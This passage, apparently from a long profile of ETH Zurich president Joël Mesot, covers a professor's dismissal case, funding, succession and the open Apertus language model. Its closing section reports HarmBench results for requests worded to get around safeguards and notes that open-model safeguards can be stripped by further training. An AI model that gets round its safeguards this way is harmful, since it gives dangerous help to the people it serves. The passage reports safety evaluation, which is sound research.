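- The Board said a warning was pointless because Carollo lacked insight. The court agreed that she had shown too little, but partly blamed ETH Zurich, which had let her work for some 15 years without raising any concern. People had complained to the ombuds office in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2016, and nobody had investigated or told her.
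- The Board said she was unsuited to the job, a ground that needs no warning. The court replied that people can learn to lead, and that supervising doctoral students alone was no longer a core task. ETH Zurich had itself announced, two days after requesting the dismissal, that every doctoral student would have at least two supervisors.
- The Board said trust had broken down. The court held that an employer cannot rely on a breakdown it helped to cause. It criticised ETH Zurich's press releases as one-sided and not always fair to her.

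Carollo had received one warning, in July 2017, for two emails in which she blamed a doctoral student for a proposal's rejection. The court gave the warning little weight because she was dismissed much later and for other conduct.

The court ruled against her on the larger questions. It found that she had breached important duties over several years and treated staff disrespectfully, and it rejected the idea of a plot as far-fetched. It also found no sex discrimination. The cases of the male professors she named were not comparable, for instance because an inquiry had only partly confirmed the accusations or the professor had admitted his failings. The Federal Administrative Court's *Judgment on the dismissal of an ETH professor* (2022), a press release in English, calls the dismissal "neither unlawful nor gender discriminatory". "Unlawful" here translates the German *missbräuchlich*, or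 abusive, which means that the employer acted for a forbidden reason. The dismissal was still unjustified, because there had been no proper warning.

The distinction decided the remedy. An abusive or discriminatory dismissal could have given her the job back, while an unjustified one brings only money. The court awarded six months' salary as a penalty for the faulty dismissal and two more as severance pay. At her 2018 salary that comes to

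278,673 × 8/12 ≈ CHF 185,800

before deductions, a third of what she had asked for. Both sides could still take the case to the Federal Supreme Court.

Most of the failures the court described happened before Mesot arrived. But the request for dismissal was made during his presidency, and the committee had told ETH Zurich quite accurately how a court would see it. The university got the outcome it wanted. It paid less than a year's salary and was subject to a public finding that its own inaction had helped create the problem.

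### Supervision and rETHink

On 14 March 2019, ETH Zurich announced the rule on two supervisors along with a longer induction for new professors, more leadership courses and coaching, and closer attention to leadership skills when choosing professors. It also promised to resolve conflicts before they grew into formal inquiries.

ETH Zurich later used the supervision rule in another case, which the Federal Administrative Court describes without naming the professor. An inquiry had found research misconduct, but the university kept the professor on because he recognised his failings. It immediately gave his existing doctoral students a second supervisor, and he agreed not to take on any new students. The committee had proposed a similar arrangement for Carollo.

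A second supervisor helps only if they do not depend on the first. The 2005 complaint against Carollo came from a doctoral student whose supervisor had lost their job after disagreements with Carollo. The rule also does not fix the other weakness in the case, that four complaints reached the ombuds office but not the university's leadership.

The wider institution also faced accusations. Another professor's allegations led to an inquiry in the physics department, which found no sign that individual members suffered constant discrimination or exclusion from leading posts. An external review found no indications of corruption or abuse of power at ETH Zurich, Swissinfo reported, but it recommended better procedures for allocating funds and filling top posts. The Swiss Federal Audit Office examined two departments in Zurich and two faculties at EPFL. It found no systematic sex discrimination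 but wanted more transparency.

Mesot's broader reform programme, rETHink, was meant to improve how the university organises itself. He could start such a programme on his own authority, but changes to the structure of departments need a majority of the Executive Board, which must first consult the staff and students affected.

### Private money: the Heilbronn campus

In 2023 ETH Zurich announced a long-term partnership with the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, named after the German retailer who built up the Lidl supermarket chain. The foundation is paying for a teaching and research centre in Heilbronn, in south-western Germany, and the plan is to create 20 professorships over 30 years. That is a large number for a single donor, equal to about 4% of the 500 or so professors ETH Zurich had when Mesot was appointed.

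Mesot made the general case for gifts of this kind in *Science in an ever-changing world* (2026), an interview in the ETH Zurich Foundation's annual report. He said public funding is the basis, but a university that wants to keep up with the world's best needs extra money to enter new fields early and build research infrastructure. "Philanthropy makes bold decisions possible – and speed," he said. The foundation raises money for ETH Zurich, and Mesot thanked its donors at the end of the interview, so he was unlikely to discuss drawbacks there.

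The ETH Act offers some protection against private donors influencing research. The ETH Board appoints every professor, whoever pays the salary, and the law guarantees freedom of teaching and research. ETH Zurich may use outside money only in ways compatible with its public tasks. But donors can still influence the choice of subject. If a foundation offers chairs in one field, the university will have more professors in that field than it would otherwise have chosen, even if each is completely independent.

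Another worry is that politicians will treat gifts as a reason to pay less. Under the Act, the federal contribution does not depend on the amount or purpose of the outside money the universities bring in, so the Heilbronn money cannot be deducted from ETH Zurich's share. Parliament could still lower the total for some other reason.

### Federal cuts: Relief Package 27

Relief Package 27 is a federal programme of spending cuts that starts in 2027. In March 2025 the ETH Board discussed how to divide the money for 2026 and the outlook for later years under pressure from the package, according to the ETH Board's *President of ETH Zurich Joël Mesot to hand over the baton* (2025).

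A president has few ways to respond to a cut like this. He has no vote on the total or on how it is divided, and he cannot raise tuition fees. Since May 2025, Parliament has required students who come to Switzerland from abroad to study to pay at least three times the normal fee, and the ETH Board sets the actual amounts. The president can find savings inside the university, raise money from outside it, and argue his case in public. In the ETH Zurich Foundation interview, Mesot said that public funding "continues to be essential" and presented donations as an addition to it. It is harder to describe a donor's 20 professorships as an addition if the federal contribution shrinks while the university is filling them.

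The ETH Domain was also considering its own reorganisation, called "FIT for the Future". By September 2025 the four research institutes, including Mesot's old laboratory, had put forward an alternative proposal, and the ETH Board asked them to develop it further. According to the ETH Board's *Effy Vayena to join the Executive Board of ETH Zurich* (2025), it made this request at the meeting where it appointed a new vice president for ETH Zurich.

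### Second term and succession

The Federal Council confirmed Mesot in 2022 for a second term, from 2023 to 2026. In 2023 ETH Zurich and EPFL started the Coalition for Green Energy and Storage with Swiss companies to develop and produce climate-friendly energy technologies. ETH Zurich also opened the Albert Einstein School of Public Policy, which combines science and engineering with public policy. Mesot described it as a way to step up the university's dialogue with society on subjects such as digital change and the resilience of democratic institutions.

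On 6 March 2025 the ETH Board announced that Mesot would not stand for a third term. By law, a president who resigns must give only four months' notice. Mesot gave almost 22, which allowed a much longer handover. His successor had six months between being named and taking office, whereas the government had named Mesot in 2018 barely ten weeks before he started.

Mesot continued to shape the university's leadership in the meantime. At the March 2025 meeting, the Board appointed Annette Oxenius to ETH Zurich's Executive Board. In September, it chose Effy Vayena, whom Mesot had proposed, as vice president for knowledge transfer and corporate relations. She took up the post in January 2026 and will still hold it when the next president starts.

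The government appointed Günther Dissertori as the next president on 24 June 2026, for a four-year term. He is an Italian citizen from Merano in South Tyrol, took his doctorate in Innsbruck and has been a professor of particle physics since 2001. He contributed to the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN in 2012. Unlike Mesot, who came from PSI, Dissertori was already part of the university's management, as rector and Mesot's deputy since February 2022. As rector he has run teaching and begun what the Federal Council's *Günther Dissertori to become the new president of ETH Zurich* (2026) calls the university's most significant academic reform since the Bologna Process, the European overhaul of degrees.

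In the same announcement, the Federal Council credited Mesot with "establishing ETH Zurich as one of the world's leading universities". That is too generous, because when the Council appointed him in 2018, it had already called ETH Zurich a global leader in technology and natural sciences and noted its regular place near the top of international rankings. At most, he can take credit for keeping that position.

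Dissertori will also become vice president of the ETH Foundation when he takes office on 1 January 2027, and Paul Hälg, a chemist and former head of the Dätwyler industrial group, will replace Pius Baschera as the foundation's president the same day, according to the ETH Zurich Foundation's *Paul Hälg to chair the ETH Foundation's Board of Trustees* (2026).

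## How artificial intelligence entered ETH Zurich's agenda

Computer scientists led the main AI projects that ETH Zurich took up during Mesot's presidency. The university opened the ETH AI Center in 2020, his second year in office. The computer scientist Andreas Krause heads the center and also serves on the UN's advisory body on AI.

The next step was the Swiss AI Initiative, a joint programme led by ETH Zurich and EPFL to build open AI models on Swiss public computers. According to *Apertus*, EPFL's announcement of the initiative's large language model, the ETH Board provided the money and CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, provided the computing time. CSCS gave more than 10 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing.

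ETH Zurich also formed partnerships with American companies. It founded the AI Alliance with Meta, IBM, CERN and others, and the alliance had more than 140 members in 23 countries after its first year. In April 2026 the university made a research agreement with IBM, in whose laboratory Bednorz and Müller had discovered the superconductors that Mesot studied for his thesis.

A World Economic Forum biography credits Mesot with launching "various initiatives" in AI and other fields, but does not name the AI ones. The three leaders of the Apertus language model project are Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi, both professors at EPFL, and Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. Of the 17 people in the core team, 14 had a post at EPFL and six at ETH Zurich (three had both). Mesot is not among the contributors or advisers.

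### Computing time on Alps

The team trained Apertus on Alps, the supercomputer that CSCS runs in Lugano and inaugurated in the second half of 2024. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GPUs and was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to *Apertus*, the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025).

A new supercomputer normally fills up only around the middle of its life. Alps was practically full from the start, its director Thomas Schulthess said in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026). He attributed this to the AI boom, and to Apertus in particular. Training the larger of the two Apertus models occupied 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs for several months, or up to 38% of the machine. The main training run took about 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures and restarts. That was a very large part of the initiative's 10 million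 hours, which were also meant for models in other fields.

Other scientists need Alps too, for weather forecasting, chemistry and astrophysics among other things. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, acknowledged that people disagree about how to share out the computing time, as Ibrahim (2026) reported for Swissinfo in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

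### What "fully open" covers

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus on 2 September 2025, the day the telecoms company Swisscom (2025) announced the launch. The name is Latin for "open".

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. Companies differ in how much of this they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main commercial models to themselves. Meta with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen have published weights, so that anyone can download and adapt the models, but they do not necessarily disclose the training data or the full code. With Apertus, the developers published:

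- the final weights and intermediate versions saved during training
- the training code
- scripts for rebuilding the training data
- the tests they used to evaluate the model

The licence allows commercial use. Outsiders can also check which texts went into the model, which is impossible with Llama. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the training would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, and few universities have that many.

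Leandro von Werra, head of research at Hugging Face, which hosts the model, told Swissinfo that Apertus was "not totally unique" but "still a trailblazer" because of its scale. Other groups had already released fully open models, but none that had 70 billion parameters and was trained on this much text.

### Training data and copyright

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for correcting the weights. For the larger model this gives

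6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which is close to the team's own, more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴.

Apertus was first trained on text from 1,811 languages, and about 40% of that text was not in English. The later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, covered 149 languages, and the tests covered 94, so Apertus may not be able to hold a conversation in all 1,811.

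The team used only openly available text and tried to respect its owners' wishes. Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated collectors should leave alone. The team applied the preferences that sites had stated by January 2025 to older collections as well, so if a newspaper had recently opted out, its articles were also removed from text collected years before. The team also filtered out personal information and toxic content. It aimed to comply with the data provisions of the EU AI Act.

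Language models can also memorise texts and reproduce them word for word, which is a problem for copyright. To prevent this, the team used the Goldfish objective. The training process normally corrects a model on every token, but this method skips some tokens, leaving gaps in every passage the model learns. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones to skip, so the gaps stay in the same places whenever the passage recurs.

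To test it, the team planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times. It then gave the model the start of each extract and compared its continuation with the original. On average the overlap was no greater than for books the model had never seen.

The method failed for 22 of the 10,672 extracts, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. The web has many copies of these works with different line breaks, which change the calculation and move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. This is harmless for old books, but it could also happen with a recent text that many websites have copied in slightly different forms.

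### Test results

The next table compares the larger Apertus model at its release with Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, which have open weights, and OLMo 2, which is fully open. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
| Mathematics (Hendrycks Math) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 44.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 69.0 |
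| Regional knowledge, 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 |

Apertus scored about half as high as Llama in mathematics. It also scored lower than Llama on the Apertus team's own test of questions about Switzerland. The report's appendix lists possible Swiss data that the team had not used in the main training, so Apertus may be able to improve on those questions.

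Apertus was clearly better than Llama at translating Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, into German. Translating from standard written Romansh, it scored 44.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while Llama scored 35.6. Both models were much weaker when translating into Romansh.

Users of Apertus often attribute its weaknesses to its openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that a truly open model has to do without some data and that this affects performance. That is probably part of the reason, but OLMo 2 is also fully open, has fewer than half as many parameters, and scored higher than Apertus in general knowledge and mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had gone through an extra round of reinforcement learning, in which a model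 practises on tasks and is rewarded for correct answers. They had not yet done this with Apertus.

### The first year

Some users called Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its launch. Expectations may have been part of the problem, since USI, the university in Lugano, had presented it as "a European alternative to American giants" in its announcement *Apertus* (2025). The developers describe it more modestly, as a base on which others can build applications.

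By September 2026 users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. This is a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times or never run it. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred modified versions. The best documented uses are:

- The canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with Apertus. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages and does not want to send them to a commercial provider.
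- Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.
- EPFL researchers used it as one of the foundations for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical language models.

These are mostly jobs where confidentiality or knowing the training data matters more than top performance. Apertus has done less well where accuracy comes first. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested it in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Apertus did worse than commercial models on Liip's most important criterion, which is whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used it for any client by September 2026. Some of the errors came from the software around the model. For example, a wrong figure for Zurich's population was partly due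 to a search component that had failed to pick the latest source.

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), it can process images and audio, and is better at reasoning and using other software. Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds AI systems for clients, prefers Apertus for many translation jobs. It confirmed that the model's reasoning had improved, but found it still behind other open-weight models at tasks with several independent steps, such as comparing and booking flights. One of the company's managers estimated that the first version had been about two years behind the best American models at launch. Version 2.0 should follow in 2027, after Mesot has left office.

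### Mesot's case for public AI

In January 2026, Mesot wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Scaling trustworthy AI* that governments have agreed on principles such as fairness and transparency, but that building them into working systems is harder. He thinks universities are well placed to do this because they serve the public and are independent of commercial and political pressure, which makes them "honest brokers". He cited Apertus as an example of ETH Zurich and its partners acting on what they say.

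In April 2026 he went further and told the ETH Zurich Foundation that Apertus was "the start of AI development based on Swiss and European values". The data rules partly support this claim, as does the Swiss AI Charter, a set of eleven principles that the Apertus team used to shape the model's answers on controversial subjects. In a survey, an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed that chatbots should follow them. The principles include preventing harm, respectful communication and sound reasoning, which would probably be about as popular in Canada or Japan, so the survey is little evidence that they are distinctively Swiss.

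To apply the charter, the team gave its full text to Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it rate possible answers from 1 to 9. They then trained Apertus towards the higher-rated answers. Qwen3's interpretation of the charter depended on its own training. The team checked the ratings on answers that Qwen3 itself had deliberately made worse, which is a reasonable test of whether it can tell good answers from bad ones, but not of whether Swiss readers would rank them the same way.

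### Sovereign but not autonomous

EPFL describes the project's long-term goal as "a sovereign AI infrastructure", an open alternative to commercial models. In Schulthess's view, Switzerland can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

The training of Apertus supports his view. The developers can inspect and change the model, any Swiss office with suitable computers can run it, and no foreign company can switch it off. But the chips in Alps are American, and the training code extends Nvidia's. When a fault in the chips' driver software made performance unpredictable, the engineers at CSCS could only switch off the feature that caused it. Another fault left file data stuck in memory that the GPUs needed. The engineers worked around it, but a full fix required a new driver.

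Switzerland controls its current model but depends on foreign suppliers for the next one. Mesot's claim about values still holds, since a country can choose its own data and rules without making its own chips. Saying that the country is independent of foreign technology companies would be a much larger claim.

### Where the graduates go

Keeping researchers may be a bigger problem than getting chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich and recruit researchers trained there. Krause said that a large share of the ETH AI Center's graduates move to big technology companies, and called this a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), which drew on reporting by the newspaper NZZ. Nobody knows exactly how many make this move, and some of those who do stay in Switzerland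 to work in the companies' local offices.

This weakens one of the better arguments for Apertus. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), defends the model partly as a training project, because few students anywhere get to work on a modern language model. If many of Apertus's students then join Google, the public will have helped pay to train Google's staff. But the published code and data remain available to anyone who continues the work.

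The companies also support the university directly. Google gave the ETH AI Center 500,000 francs in 2026, and three doctoral students received money and mentors from the company. The donation is less than twice the annual salary ETH Zurich was paying Marcella Carollo in 2018, so it hardly gives Google control of the centre. Internships, mentors and job offers probably have more influence on what young researchers work on. Mesot's picture of universities free from commercial pressure is too simple for this field, because the same companies are donors, partners and future employers.

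### Risk, regulation and jobs

Mesot supports AI regulation in general terms, writing in the World Economic Forum's *These 3 GenAI examples show the power of science diplomacy* (2025) that generative AI has "risks and imperfections that require guidance and regulation". His main example was a joint project of ETH Zurich, EPFL, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the ETH spin-off LatticeFlow AI. The partners turned the EU AI Act's legal language into measurable technical requirements, then tested how well existing models met them.

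Mesot wants technical degrees to include ethics and work across disciplines, so that engineers think about the effects of what they build. The Albert Einstein School of Public Policy also offers public officials discussions on digitalisation and AI. Mesot discussed jobs in his farewell interview with the news site watson on 6 December 2026, Walker's *Welche Berufe wird es bald nicht mehr geben?* ("Which occupations will soon disappear?", 2026).

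He has said little about the safety of the most capable AI systems. His two World Economic Forum articles deal with fairness, privacy, transparency and legal compliance. Neither discusses how people might lose control of an advanced system or use one to build weapons.

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards with further training, and its developers cannot recall it. The Apertus developers therefore relied on filtering the training data and left protection against deliberate manipulation to whoever runs the model. On HarmBench, a test of dangerous requests, the larger Apertus model gave harmful responses to about 10% of direct requests and 36% of those worded to get around its safeguards. Llama 3.3 did worse on both, at 25% and 42%. The team also tested by hand whether Apertus would help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other dangers, and found no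 reason to delay the release.

Publishing the weights was defensible for a model some two years behind the best, but it would be harder to defend for a much more capable version. In his case for open AI, Mesot does not address when publishing weights becomes too dangerous.
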